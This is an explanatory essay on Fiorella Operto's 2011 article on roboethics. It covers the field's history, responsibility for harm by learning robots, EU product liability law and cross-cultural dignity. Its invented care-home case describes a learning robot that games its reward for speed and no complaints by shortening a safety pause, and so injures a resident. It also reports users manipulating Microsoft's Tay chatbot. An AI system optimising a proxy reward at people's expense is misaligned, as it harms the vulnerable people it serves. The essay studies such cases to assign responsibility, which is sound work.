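# Fiorella Operto's "Ethics in Advanced Robotics" (2011)

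## What is the article, and what led to it?

*Ethics in Advanced Robotics*, by Fiorella Operto, is an article about the ethical, legal and societal (ELS) issues that advanced robots raise. It appeared in the March 2011 issue of *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* (volume 18, issue 1, pages 72 to 78, DOI 10.1109/MRA.2010.940155), a quarterly from the robotics society of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The claims below about the article's contents come from its abstract, page 75 and the guest editors' summary in the same issue.

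Operto wrote from the School of Robotics (Scuola di Robotica) in Genoa. The roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio founded this association in 2000 to study the relationship between robotics and society, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Gianmarco Veruggio*. Operto's article is a participant's account. She helped organise the 2004 symposium that launched the field, and later sat on the organising committee of a Rome symposium, "Robotics: a new science", about which Hankins (2008) interviewed her.

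The article's field is roboethics, which Veruggio and Operto define as the applied ethics of the people who design, make and use robots. Applied ethics is moral philosophy applied to a particular field, such as medicine or computing. Newcomers often mistake roboethics in this sense for a code of behaviour for the robots.

### The end of the "robot segregation era"

In the abstract, Operto observes that academic and professional interest in ELS issues has grown since 2003, while the general public has taken an interest only occasionally, when researchers make striking statements or a sensitive application appears. She ties this growth to the rapid development of service robots, which do useful tasks for people outside industrial production, such as in homes and hospitals. She writes that their arrival marked the end of the "robot segregation era".

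The segregation is physical and social. Older kinds of factory robots work apart from the public, often behind a fence, and the people who deal with them have training. Paolo Dario, a roboticist in Pisa, drew the same contrast in a remark that appears in Veruggio's *The Birth of Roboethics* (2005). He said that the traditional engineer built industrial robots for specialised technical users, whereas the new task was to build robots able to cooperate with humans. A care robot's user may be a child or a patient with dementia, who cannot be expected to know what the machine can and cannot do.

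Operto's abstract describes the two developments as going "hand in hand" but doesn't explain the causal link between them. The issue's guest editors, Veruggio, Solis and Van der Loos, explain more of that link in *Roboethics*. Robots that live with people will learn their tastes and habits, which threatens privacy. Children, older people and patients may suffer psychologically from interacting with robots. Someone will have to bear civil and criminal liability when an autonomous robot does damage. The editors expected demand for robots to come from ageing societies, which would want them as domestic workers, nurses and caregivers.

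Much of the discussion of roboethics concerned problems that had not yet occurred. In 2006 the first large document on the subject still described robotics as a science that had met no practical ethical cases or dramatic situations. Veruggio saw this as a reason for roboticists to discuss ethics before troubling events forced them to. He had argued in 2005 that nuclear physicists and genetic engineers faced the ethics of their fields' applications only under such pressure, and that in many countries an alarmed public then called for a halt or strict controls.

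### From Sanremo to the Roadmap

In *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, a conference paper, Veruggio says he coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. *The Pransky interview* links the word to his teaching. He ran "live-science" sessions with Italian school classes during polar expeditions in 2001 and 2002, and continued this kind of outreach through the School of Robotics. Operto's starting date of 2003 refers to the growth of interest in the issues, so it does not contradict Veruggio's.

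Dario and the theologian José María Galván had earlier developed "technoethics", a forerunner of the idea. Galván spoke on the ethical dimension of technology at a workshop on humanoid robots in Tokyo in 2001, and IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine printed his essay on the subject in December 2003, well before Operto's article.

The First International Symposium on Roboethics met at Villa Nobel in Sanremo, Italy, on 30 and 31 January 2004. The School of Robotics organised it with Dario's laboratory at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. Philosophers, jurists, sociologists and anthropologists met with roboticists, and the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui classified the attitudes she heard. Some roboticists considered their work strictly technical and saw no social or moral responsibility in it. Others asked short-term questions of good and bad, such as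 whether a robot would respect social conventions or help elderly people. A few thought about the long term, particularly whether industrialised countries should develop robotics differently so that poorer countries would benefit. Commenting on this classification, Veruggio warned that people who judge robots "good" or "bad" by current conventions are using the contemporary values of the industrialised countries. This warning was an early sign of the problem Operto took up in 2011, that people in the debate were relying on unstated moral assumptions.

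According to Veruggio (2010), in *Roboethics*, the Sanremo symposium also proposed a technical committee on roboethics to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society. The society set one up in 2004, with Dario, Ron Arkin and Kazuo Tanie as its members. Its job was to promote discussion among researchers, philosophers and ethicists, and to support shared tools for handling ethical questions in robotics research. The committee held a workshop in Barcelona on 18 April 2005, during the society's main annual conference, and Veruggio chaired another at the same conference in 2007. By about 2010 he was a co-chair of the committee, with Atsuo Takanishi and Matthias Scheutz.

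Meanwhile EURON, a European Union network for robotics research, had agreed in 2005 to pay for a longer workshop, the Roboethics Atelier. Veruggio first announced it for Rome in October 2005, but it took place in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006, with the School of Robotics as coordinator. Veruggio and Operto (2006), in *Roboethics*, list the criteria for choosing participants: earlier activity in technoethics or roboethics, a cross-cultural attitude, and an interest in applied ethics. These criteria suited a working meeting, but they largely excluded the roboticists in Cerqui's survey who thought ethics was none of their business, so any agreement reached in Genoa was among people who already cared about the subject.

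The result was the Roboethics Roadmap, a survey of ethically sensitive issues in robotics. Release 1.1, which Veruggio (2006), in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, presented in July of that year, runs to 42 pages and draws on more than 50 contributors from the sciences and the humanities. They divided robotics into eight fields:

- humanoids
- advanced production systems
- robot servants and intelligent homes
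- network robotics
- outdoor robotics
- health care and quality of life
- military robotics
- "edutainment", meaning educational kits, toys and entertainment

The plan for each field was to cover benefits, problems and recommendations. The problems for humanoids, for instance, include behaviour that designers cannot predict, the difficulty of tracing why a robot acted as it did, and the chance that someone with bad intentions takes control of it.

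The Roadmap's contributors looked about ten years ahead, so they only touched on robot consciousness, free will and emotions. Their subject was the ethics of human designers, manufacturers and users. They declined to call the Roadmap a declaration of principles, saying that nobody had appointed them to write one. This was less than Veruggio had hoped for in 2005, when he wanted the workshop to define a "Rosetta Stone" of ethical guidelines, adjusted to different cultures and religions. The Roadmap does list principles to follow, drawing on human rights charters, but its contributors present it as a directory of topics, open to revision. Operto's article addresses the continuing lack of agreement on the foundations.

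Roboethics had gained some standing by 2011. Veruggio's 2015 slides, hosted by the Nexa Center (2024) in Turin, list a 2008 chapter in the *Springer Handbook of Robotics* and the 2011 special issue among the field's milestones. Nearly all of this history comes from Veruggio and Operto, who had an interest in presenting the field as a success. However, their dates are consistent across their papers, and *Outreach initiative*, from the Barcelona robotics institute IRI, also places the official start of roboethics at Sanremo.

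### The special issue

The March 2011 issue was the magazine's first on roboethics. Veruggio edited the special section with Jorge Solis and Machiel Van der Loos. They received many submissions for limited space and gave priority to broad articles that could orient a reader new to the subject, leaving deeper treatment of military robots and biorobotics to later issues. Operto's article came last of seven. The other six were these:

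- David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić examine robots that help patients through social interaction, with attention to deception, autonomy and justice.
- Noel and Amanda Sharkey draw on cognitive psychology to weigh the risks and benefits of robot carers and pets for children and the elderly.
- Lichocki, Billard and Kahn (2011), in *The ethical landscape of robotics*, survey the issues that other writers had raised about service robots and lethal battlefield robots, beginning with who is responsible when an autonomous system harms someone.
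- Powers (2011), in *Adaptation of Programmed Constraints*, proposes to build ethical behaviour into computers step by step, adding constraints as the machines acquire abilities that matter morally.
- Pericle Salvini and colleagues report on DustCart, a mobile robot that collected rubbish bags in a small Italian town, and on the legal and social questions the trial raised.
- Peter Asaro considers crimes that people could commit through robots at a distance, where several countries' laws may apply at once.

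In their introduction, the editors ask whether robotics needs its own ethics or whether general ethical principles are enough. They answer that it needs new cultural and legal tools, because humanity has never directly faced the cases that robots will bring. Operto had been more cautious in a joint interview with Veruggio in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*. She said that roboethics "was not born without parents". Researchers in computer ethics and bioethics had already studied many of its problems, including technological addiction, the autonomy and accountability of artificial systems, and people's emotional bonds with machines.

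Her version is the more convincing of the two. Few items on the editors' list are new on their own. Databases threatened privacy long before household robots did, and product liability is an old branch of law. A service robot is new in combining these issues in one machine that moves about a home, learns from its occupants and acts without a person steering it. That combination may well call for new rules, but it is no reason to start moral philosophy over, and Operto did not try to. She places roboethics beside computer ethics (p. 75), as part of a wider movement that extended moral thinking beyond dealings between humans to animals, the environment and the things people make.

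### Three levels of ethics

Because people from many disciplines had joined the debate, the guest editors thought they should define its terms. They distinguish three levels at which ethics and robotics meet.

**Roboethics** is human ethics applied to robotics. Like bioethics, it tries to answer questions raised by progress in a particular field, and it updates ideas such as the dignity and integrity of the person to do so.

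**Machine ethics**, which the editors also call "robot ethics", concerns the code of conduct that designers put into a robot's artificial intelligence so that it behaves acceptably towards people and the environment. Powers's article belongs to this level, which the editors say depends on roboethics because humans must decide what counts as acceptable before anyone can program it. They add that robots are machines, unaware of their creators' choices, so the creators bear the moral responsibility for what robots do.

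**Robot's ethics**, with an apostrophe, would be the morality of a robot that had a conscience and could choose its actions with full understanding of their consequences. The editors think only such a robot could be called a moral agent or said to have rights and responsibilities, but they set the idea aside as speculation. Veruggio gave a blunter reason in the interview with Operto, saying that human beings everywhere should have their human rights before anyone discusses rights for robots.

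The scheme was still fairly new. In that interview, Veruggio had spoken of only two schools and had described the rival to roboethics as the study of technical safety and security procedures for robots. In the 2011 version, machine ethics has the larger task of providing a code of conduct for "all situations" in which a robot meets people, which covers far more than safety engineering. The Barcelona institute later used a similar division, whose speculative third strand included robots' rights and the possible emergence of strong artificial intelligence.

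The three levels contain a philosophical position that other people in the same debate rejected. The Roadmap of 2006 had recorded several views of what a robot is, including that of the philosopher Luciano Floridi. He held that an artificial agent can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, as long as it can perform actions with good or evil effects. Floridi called this "mind-less morality". The editors' definitions are not neutral, because they exclude his view by making conscience and freedom necessary for moral agency.

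According to the editors' summary, Operto outlines a brief history of roboethics and argues that participants need to uncover the philosophical assumptions beneath their debate so that they can find common ground for principles and regulatory guidelines. She does some of this on page 75, where she sets out utilitarian and Kantian ideas of responsibility side by side and introduces human rights as a possible meeting point for people with different moral traditions.

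## Who is responsible when a robot causes harm?

Operto calls responsibility one of the central themes of applied ethics and discusses it for most of page 75. Her argument is general, so an invented case will help test it.

Suppose a care home buys a robot that helps residents out of their chairs. The robot learns from experience, and a lift scores better if it is quick and the resident doesn't complain. It was originally programmed to pause for thirty seconds between sitting a resident upright and standing them up. Residents find the pause tedious, so over some weeks the robot shortens it to almost nothing. Then it lifts an 84-year-old woman too fast, her blood pressure drops, and she faints and breaks a hip. Four parties might have to answer for this: the designer who chose what the robot would learn from, the company that made and sold it, the care home that owns it, and the care assistant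 who was using it.

### Cause and duty

Operto distinguishes two main meanings of responsibility. The first concerns who caused an action and its effects. She links it to utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results. The second concerns a person's motives for acting, and she links it to deontological ethics, the ethics of duty associated with Kant.

Looking at causes or motives does little to show who is responsible for the woman's broken hip. All four parties helped cause it, and a causal inquiry doesn't rank them. All four also had good motives, since they wanted her safely on her feet.

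Operto's pairings are also loose. Utilitarianism is a theory about which actions are right, and a utilitarian need not hold responsible whoever caused a harm, because it might do more good to hold responsible whoever can best prevent the next one. The Kantian pairing is odder. Operto writes that in Kantian ethics "the individual assesses the consequences of his or her actions", but on the usual account, Kant denied that consequences give an action its moral worth. He asked what principle the person acted on, and whether that person could will everyone to act on it. Operto cites the sociologist Max Weber for the ethics of intentions, but her wording about Kant better fits Weber's ethic of responsibility, in which people answer for the foreseeable results of what they do. Weber contrasted this with an ethic of conviction in 1919.

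One way to fix this is to say that people can have a duty to find out the likely effects of their actions. The designer's good intentions are then not enough, because she also had to ask what a robot rewarded for speed might do to a frail person. Operto doesn't put it this way, but the rest of her argument works better if she means something like it.

### Eichmann and Hiroshima

According to Operto, the twentieth century undermined the old beliefs about which authority a person must answer to, as individuals set their consciences against nation, church and traditional social roles. The Second World War then discredited a comfortable division of labour in which engineers dealt with engineering, doctors dealt with medicine and soldiers obeyed. Her two examples are the trial of Adolf Eichmann and the debate that followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Eichmann defended his part in the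 murder of Europe's Jews by saying that he had obeyed orders within his administrative duties and had neither decided on the whole project nor known of it.

René von Schomberg, a European Commission official whom Operto cites later, also discusses Eichmann and the atomic bomb in *From the ethics of technology towards an ethics of knowledge policy* (2007). He acknowledges that historians have since argued that Eichmann was highly motivated, which makes Eichmann a poor example of a mere functionary. He asks whether the person responsible for the atomic bomb was Robert Oppenheimer, who led its design; President Truman, who ordered its use; President Roosevelt, who set up the project; or even Claude Eatherly, who flew the reconnaissance plane that gave the go-ahead over Hiroshima and became a symbol of remorse.

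Eichmann's case is a reason to hold individuals to account despite their roles, but Hiroshima is a reason to doubt that any one individual can bear all the responsibility. Operto draws a more modest lesson from both, that a role does not set the limits of responsibility, and this seems right. The designer of the care robot can't treat falls as only the nurses' concern, and the care home can't leave the robot's learning entirely to engineers.

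Operto adds that law and conscience often conflict, as over the death penalty, abortion, euthanasia and animal rights. She concludes that responsibility now means more than causing something. It also requires that actions conform to a set of duties, which makes the analysis of consequences "less decisive".

### When actions escape their authors

Operto adds that in a complex technological society, the results of an action can be extremely hard to estimate and may even be the opposite of what the person intended. She calls this the heterogenesis of ends. In support, she cites the French thinker Edgar Morin's "ecology of action", the idea that once a person acts, the action combines with social models and with other people's actions and reactions, and the person cannot predict the final result.

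The care robot fits this description well. Its designer tried to make it gentle by rewarding it for receiving no complaints. That choice, combined with impatient residents and a reward for speed, made the robot rough.

Operto sees a "vacancy" in the attribution of individual responsibility when a robot's actions have unpredictable results. But such results leave a vacancy only if responsibility depends on causing or foreseeing a particular outcome. Operto also says that duties now count for more than consequences, and designers still have duties, such as testing the robot with frail people, even if the outcome surprises them. Unpredictability excuses only someone who did everything that could reasonably be asked, so responsibility depends largely on how much anyone can know in advance about a robot that learns.

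### Why learning robots are hard to predict

Buyers would like a manual that guarantees how a robot will behave in normal conditions. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, doubt that manufacturers of learning robots can always write one. They begin with a major theory of machine learning that sets a fairly demanding standard for success. It is known as PAC, for "probably approximately correct". The learner receives random examples from a fixed source and must work out a rule, *h*, using a reasonable amount of computation. It succeeds if

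P(error(*h*) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here error(*h*) is the chance that the rule is wrong about a new example from the same source, and ε and δ are margins that can be as small as one likes.

If the care robot met this standard with ε at 0.001 and performed 200 lifts a day, it could still misjudge one lift every five days on average. Marino and Tamburrini's central point about PAC learning is that the guarantee limits how often errors happen but not how severe they are, so a rare error may be disastrous.

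Real problems often fail to meet the theory's conditions. Some classes of fairly simple logical rules are provably not learnable in this sense. The theory also assumes that the learner has access to rules close to the correct one, which is hard to check when nobody can write the correct rule down, as in Marino and Tamburrini's example of recognising tigers in pictures. Finally, it assumes that the training examples contain no mistakes. A resident's complaints are poor data by that standard, since some people complain about everything and others never do.

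Engineers usually train a system on one set of examples and test it on another. A good score is evidence of future performance only if both sets represent the conditions in which the system will be used. Otherwise the system may have overfitted, meaning it has learned a rule that fits the training examples when another rule, no better on those examples, would do better across all cases. Marino and Tamburrini cite an experiment with ID3, a method for learning decision trees, in which overfitting reduced accuracy by 10 to 25 per cent on most of five tasks with noisy data. A company that tried its lifting robot only on healthy volunteers could get excellent results in both training and testing without ever seeing anyone faint. Whether past cases represent future ones is the philosophical problem of induction, which Marino and Tamburrini think is as hard for engineers to solve as for scientists.

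The robot in the care home also kept learning after delivery, so the company had never tested the routine that injured the woman.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued from this unpredictability to a "responsibility gap". As Marino and Tamburrini set it out, his argument has four steps:

1. The programmers, manufacturers and users of a learning robot may be unable to predict what it will do in normal use.
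2. None of them therefore has full control over the chain of events that leads from building and using the robot to the damage.
3. People are responsible only for what they control.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for the damage, because there is no one else to hold responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines. In their survey in the same issue as Operto's article, Lichocki and colleagues report that he recommended insurance, so that everyone involved would share the costs when no single person was responsible. They present his view and the objections to it without taking a side.

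Marino and Tamburrini reject the third step as a general rule. The law has long held people responsible for damage they did not control. Parents who failed to supervise their children may have to pay for what the children do, and similar rules cover pet and factory owners. Producers are responsible for their goods under the principle *ubi commoda ibi incommoda* (roughly, whoever takes the benefits also takes the burdens). In such cases the main questions are which kinds of damage a society is willing to tolerate and how to distribute the compensation.

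This only partly answers Matthias. It explains who could pay the injured woman's hospital bill, but someone can pay for damage without being to blame for it. Marino and Tamburrini allow that a lack of control may rule out moral responsibility, yet they conclude that there is no responsibility gap.

The second step of the argument is more open to objection. Nobody fully controls an employee or a dog either, yet employers and owners can still be responsible for the harm they cause. The designer could not control each lift, but she could have set a minimum length for the pause. The company decided that the robot would go on learning after the sale. The care home could have checked from time to time how the robot was lifting people. If engineers know that a learning system is unpredictable, releasing it without limits is a choice with a foreseeable risk. The gap remains only where everyone took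 proper precautions and harm followed anyway, which looks much like an ordinary accident.

Microsoft took a similar position in March 2016, after users taught its chatbot Tay to post bigoted remarks. The company took Tay offline, apologised, and said it would bring the chatbot back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft accepted responsibility for anticipating abuse, although it disowned the remarks.

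A few philosophers would hold the robot itself responsible. Lichocki and colleagues report general agreement against this, on the ground that present computers have no intentions. Ordinary intuitions are less settled. In interviews they cite by Friedman and Millett, 83 per cent of computer science undergraduates attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, and 21 per cent consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. These students knew something about how computers work, so people in a care home may be even more inclined to blame a friendly-looking care robot. But blaming the robot would not help the woman with the broken hip, and it would free four other parties from responsibility.

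### Foresight before blame

Operto turns to researchers who look for shared responsibility where it is "impossible or vain" to identify individual responsibility. Her main example is von Schomberg, who argues that modern societies have divided work into so many specialised roles that responsibility for the whole is no longer visible. Each specialist answers for a narrower area, each person moves among more roles, and institutions such as science and engineering largely regulate themselves. He says the chance of finding one individual responsible for the results of collective action has become "infinitely small", and that it is unreasonable even to try.

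He would replace this with collective co-responsibility, under which everyone has a duty to join the public debate about technology unless they have a good reason not to. Formal assessments of new technologies would support that debate, and constitutions might have to change to make room for it. He also proposes "foresight and knowledge assessment", in which institutions examine how good the available knowledge is and look for gaps before anyone relies on it. For robotics, he asks who will decide, under which procedures, on what issue and by when.

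In Operto's summary, the quality of the knowledge determines the ethical value of the applications, and researchers must constantly ensure "maximum precision of predictions". Von Schomberg does not make that last demand. He thinks predictions about the future have been very poor, and he wants people to judge foresight by its plausibility instead of its accuracy. His version is better and, unlike Operto's, is compatible with Morin's view that the results of actions are beyond prediction. A panel of experts could not have predicted that this robot would drop this pause in this care home, but they could have noticed that nobody had data on how frail people cope with faster lifts and asked for a trial or a fixed minimum pause.

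Operto then quotes Abbe Mowshowitz, an expert in computer ethics, who calls it "both mistaken and harmful" to blame social problems on "autonomous technology". He argues that doing so encourages people to believe they cannot make significant choices and draws attention away from those who hold power. Mowshowitz (2008), in *Technology as excuse for questionable ethics*, adds that a society that fails to assign responsibility for decisions about conventional technology will find it harder to deal with the ethical and social challenges of robots. An article on AIhub raises the same concern about AI, warning that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" diverts scrutiny from the human decisions behind its training, permissions and deployment.

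Operto presents these two views side by side on page 75, but Mowshowitz's complaint also counts against shared responsibility, because people can avoid responsibility by blaming "the system" as easily as by blaming "the technology". After the fall, the company could blame the way the care home used the robot, the care home could blame the company's software, and both could call the accident a collective failure.

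Blame can also fall on the person with the least power. In a discussion that the National Academies published, a speaker named Ito described a "moral crumple zone", using the example of a driver who must supervise a self-driving car. The driver can't realistically keep paying attention on a dull road, but is still responsible for a crash. The care assistant is in much the same position if the robot's manual tells staff to supervise every lift.

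The two views can be reconciled if von Schomberg drops the claim that it is unreasonable to hold any one individual responsible for the side effects of collective action. The philosopher John Ladd, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, pointed out that one person's being responsible does not mean that others are not. Sharing responsibility does not make each person less responsible. One can therefore accept a collective duty to look ahead and still hold individuals to account afterwards.

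For this to work, the collective process must assign each duty to a particular person or organisation. The designer sets a minimum pause. The company tests the robot with frail people and watches for changes after delivery. The care home reviews the robot's behaviour and can switch its learning off, and the assistant stops a lift if the resident looks unwell. After an accident, an investigator can then ask who failed to carry out which duty.

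### From moral theory to product liability

Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, would start with the law instead of moral theory. He argues that no moral theory is generally accepted, whereas courts usually do a "pretty good job" of settling questions of responsibility. He also expects legal requirements to be the first thing that compels engineers to build ethical robots. His model is the corporation, which courts can compel to pay for the harm its products do even though it is not a human moral agent. In the passage Operto quotes, Mowshowitz likewise praises the law for treating the corporation as a "fictional person". Asaro thinks the designers of a self-driving car take over the responsibility a driver would have had.

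These arguments were readily available to Operto. The International Review of Information Ethics had published Asaro's article and Marino and Tamburrini's in the same 2006 issue as an article she wrote with Veruggio.

Lichocki and colleagues summarise how Asaro later applied Anglo-American civil law to robots. If the company knew that the pause tended to shrink and told nobody, it could be liable for failure to warn. If it didn't know but could easily have foreseen the danger, it could be liable for failure to take proper care. Criminal law fits less well, because only a moral agent can commit a crime, and a robot isn't one.

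Operto's own examples of the death penalty and euthanasia show the weakness of a legal approach, since many people think the law on them is wrong. Asaro grants that legal and moral responsibility differ and offers the law only as a starting point. He also warns against treating robots as moral agents too early, because people could then escape responsibility for what they do through them. In 2016, the European Parliament considered a step in that direction, a draft suggestion to make sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" with rights and obligations. It did not pass in its original form.

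The European Union has since put the responsibility on companies. Its revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, entered into force in December 2024 and covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products, including any care robot already in use in a European home by that date.

Under both directives, an injured person must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not show that the manufacturer was at fault. The 1985 text left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly covers software, including AI systems, except free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must also consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after the sale. Manufacturers can't escape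 liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from software, updates or missing safety updates under their control.

If the lifting robot went on sale in 2027, these rules would help the injured woman considerably. It would not be enough for the company to argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory. A court could order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made it excessively difficult for her to prove a defect or a causal link, the court could presume it once she had shown that it was likely. A firm that supplied the learning software separately might also be liable. The company could normally still argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but this defence would probably not help here, since doctors have long known that frail people can faint when they stand up quickly.

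The directive does not cover the care home as the robot's owner, or the assistant as its user. A claim against either would therefore depend on national law, and the woman would usually have to prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

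## Can people of different cultures agree on what human dignity requires of robots?

A European court can decide whether a lifting robot was defective, but it would find it harder to decide whether the robot treated a resident with dignity, and people elsewhere might disagree with its answer. On page 75, Operto looks for common ground in "rights ethics", the view that human rights are the most important thing that people of different cultures and moral outlooks share. She adds that human rights can reasonably be seen as the "final manifestation of universal ethics".

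Operto claims more than she needs when she calls human rights the final form of ethics, and the claim will not persuade anyone who rejects human rights. People can agree on a list of rights while disagreeing about what justifies it. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported something like this from the consultations before the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, where people with opposed ideologies accepted the same rights as long as nobody asked them why. Such an agreement would be enough for writing rules about robots.

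Human rights suit roboethics well enough as a starting point, even though Operto welcomes the extension of ethics to animals, the planet and human products such as robots. They would be a poor basis for animal ethics, because animals can suffer and so people can wrong them. Operto makes no such claim for robots, which matter in her ethics because of what people use them to do to each other.

### Borrowing from the charters

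Operto (2018), in *Elementi di roboetica*, cites her 2011 article on how hard it is to make ideas such as dignity and privacy universal. Roboticists and manufacturers come from countries with very different cultures. Even neighbours disagree about ethics, and philosophers offer several competing theories. The editors of the Roboethics Roadmap therefore began by asking which ethics roboethics should use. They chose the principles of the Universal Declaration and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which was proclaimed in Nice in 2000.

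Funding rules probably made this choice easier, although Operto doesn't mention them. Under the EU research programme of the time, every project had to comply with fundamental ethical principles, and applicants had to describe the ethical issues their work raised. The European Commission cited the Charter for principles such as the protection of human dignity, personal data and privacy. Veruggio quoted these rules in his 2005 paper, and they appear again in the Roadmap. European roboticists who wanted EU funding had to respect the Charter's principles whatever they thought of rights ethics.

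The Roadmap that Veruggio presented in 2006 lists these and many other international texts under the heading "Universally adopted ethical principles". The heading is too optimistic, since cultures and religions differ over what dignity, freedom, privacy and even life mean, as an earlier chapter acknowledges. The Roadmap's own list of 13 principles begins with human dignity and human rights and also includes respect for cultural diversity. Its contributors recognised that principles can conflict and wanted codes of conduct to explain how to reconcile them, but they didn't say whether human dignity and rights should take priority over cultural diversity or the reverse.

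Operto acknowledges the charters' limits, describing their principles as universally accepted "at least on paper". Some wealthy countries still have the death penalty, and in many countries the law doesn't protect the fundamental rights of women and children. Many of the Roadmap's contributors knew that a large number of states reject the principles and that those that signed the charters don't fully apply them. They also knew that the charters could not cover everything new about robots. Operto compares this with the internet, which created needs that people came to regard as rights.

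Hypocrisy is the least serious of these problems, because critics can hold a government to a promise it has broken. Rejection is worse, and fewer peoples had a say in the Universal Declaration than its name suggests. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, when much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule. The EU Charter is a regional document and was never meant to represent people elsewhere.

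For an engineer, though, the biggest problem is that the charters settle few design questions. The Universal Declaration protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, but it doesn't specify whether a care robot may store a map of a resident's bedroom, or whether her daughter may look through its camera, so two designers could accept every article and still build very different robots.

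### What dignity means in a care home

Veruggio and Operto come closer to such details in their 2010 interview. Veruggio names three things to protect when robots assist people at home: human dignity, privacy and the position of humans in the chain of control. He connects dignity with reliability because, he says, the right to dignity implies that no machine should damage a human. He also wants designers to make each robot identifiable and its evaluations and actions traceable.

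On control, Veruggio refers to a principle of "non-instrumentalization", which means that people must not become mere instruments. Later, when discussing military robots, he quotes a recommendation from the European project Ethicbots that humans should rank as high in the chain of control as cost-benefit and risk analyses allow. This qualification would let a robot overrule a person when obeying would be too dangerous. Suppose the lifting robot still has its thirty-second pause, and a resident who finds it tedious orders the robot to stand her up at once. The robot can protect her from harm only by refusing, which takes control away from her. Veruggio links dignity to safety and also wants to protect human control, but he doesn't say which matters more in a case like this.

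Veruggio's account of dignity also leaves out humiliation. A robot could lift residents safely and still humiliate them by handling them like parcels. He worries about the loss of human contact, confusion between the natural and the artificial, and technological addiction, but he treats these as psychological problems "on a different level".

Designers of social robots, which express and evoke emotions, have to model facial expressions and body language. Operto says they often use stereotypes of gender, race and class drawn from one school of psychology, and that they should consider avoiding the discriminatory or impoverished ones. For example, a care robot might speak in a submissive female voice, or use baby talk with any resident who has a foreign accent. Operto's point is a necessary addition to Veruggio's list because residents could reasonably feel insulted even if nobody was hurt,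 lost private data or lost control of the machine.

More recent research takes a similar view of dignity. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, looked for the values that researchers discuss in work on social robots in health care, education and private homes. They searched four databases for work published from 2006 to 2023, narrowed 734 filtered records to 43 papers, and sorted 235 passages from those papers into 24 topics under nine values. They then showed the results to six European experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology, in two focus groups. The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare.

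Dignity was not on the first list; the experts proposed it to replace "honour". It now covers whether a robot tricks people into treating it as human, whether it makes clear that it is artificial, and whether people feel degraded by dealing with a robot instead of a person, for example when being washed. In the table where Abbo and colleagues match papers to values, 25 of the 43 papers raise privacy and 16 raise dignity. Of those 16, 14 discuss deception or disclosure and only four discuss degradation.

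The experts also shared Operto's concern about stereotypes. They noted that a robot might reinforce gender stereotypes among schoolchildren or misread the emotions of children with different cognitive abilities or social backgrounds.

The review is good evidence of what specialists worry about, but it isn't a survey of what the public wants. It is also weak evidence of agreement between cultures, because researchers in North America or Western Europe wrote all the papers, although a few of the studies included people in Brazil and China. Abbo and colleagues acknowledge this and write that feelings of degradation vary across cultures. They have turned the list into an online tool for robot designers, the HRI Value Compass ("HRI" stands for human-robot interaction), and tried it out with 20 researchers. One of its questions is about social and cultural context, which at least reminds designers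 to consider contexts other than their own.

### Comparing cultures first

The philosopher Rafael Capurro, who founded the International Center for Information Ethics, calls for "intercultural roboethics" in *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011). He means a close study of how people with different moral backgrounds see robots. He thinks studying these differences should come before a comparative ethics that proposes norms, a field he described as still in its infancy.

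Capurro's main example is Japan. A Japanese think tank forecast that robots could fill the jobs of 3.5 million people by 2025 and save 2.1 trillion yen in insurance payments for the elderly. It also estimated that carers would save more than an hour a day, leaving people free for more important things. Capurro asks what those more important things are, and how children and old people will react to robots that take "care" of them. The answers aren't in the charters, and a roboticist in Genoa can't supply them without asking the people concerned.

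In Veruggio and Operto's interview, Veruggio acknowledges cultural differences in regulation. He says American regulators rely more on scientific data, while Europeans are building a political community as they write their rules, and the Japanese and South Koreans trust technology more and had pragmatically begun drafting guidelines. Yet his method for analysing cases has a European bias. Scholars first examine the technology, then apply shared ethical assumptions from the European and UN charters, and finally consider general cultural assumptions, including "the way we live in Europe". This is reasonable for a robot sold in Milan, but it can't show that a family in Osaka would agree with the conclusions.

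Learning what people in different cultures think doesn't settle what is right. If most people in some country approved of leaving their parents alone with a robot all day, the parents might still have good reason to complain. Generalisations about cultures can also mislead. The Roadmap's contributors wrote that Japanese mythology has no tradition of rebellious machines and always presents machines as friendly. But Capurro quotes a news report in which Hiroshi Kobayashi, the Japanese developer of a humanlike robot called Saya, says that the robot has no intelligence and is "just a tool", a view Veruggio would largely share.

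The two approaches work better together. Human rights can set a minimum, and comparison can show what a rule means to the people who live under it. Some decisions can be left to individuals without settling what most people in their country think. One care home resident may find it humiliating for a robot to bathe her, while another may prefer a robot to a stranger, and the home can let each of them choose. But they only have a choice if the home still has staff to do the bathing. Some residents may also be unable to give informed consent, a problem that experts consulted by Abbo and colleagues raised about data collection in nursing homes.

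### Building good conduct into the robot

Capurro quotes the organisers of a 2005 symposium on machine ethics, who said the time had come to add "an ethical dimension to at least some machines". They suggested that all fear of machine intelligence stems from the lack of this dimension.

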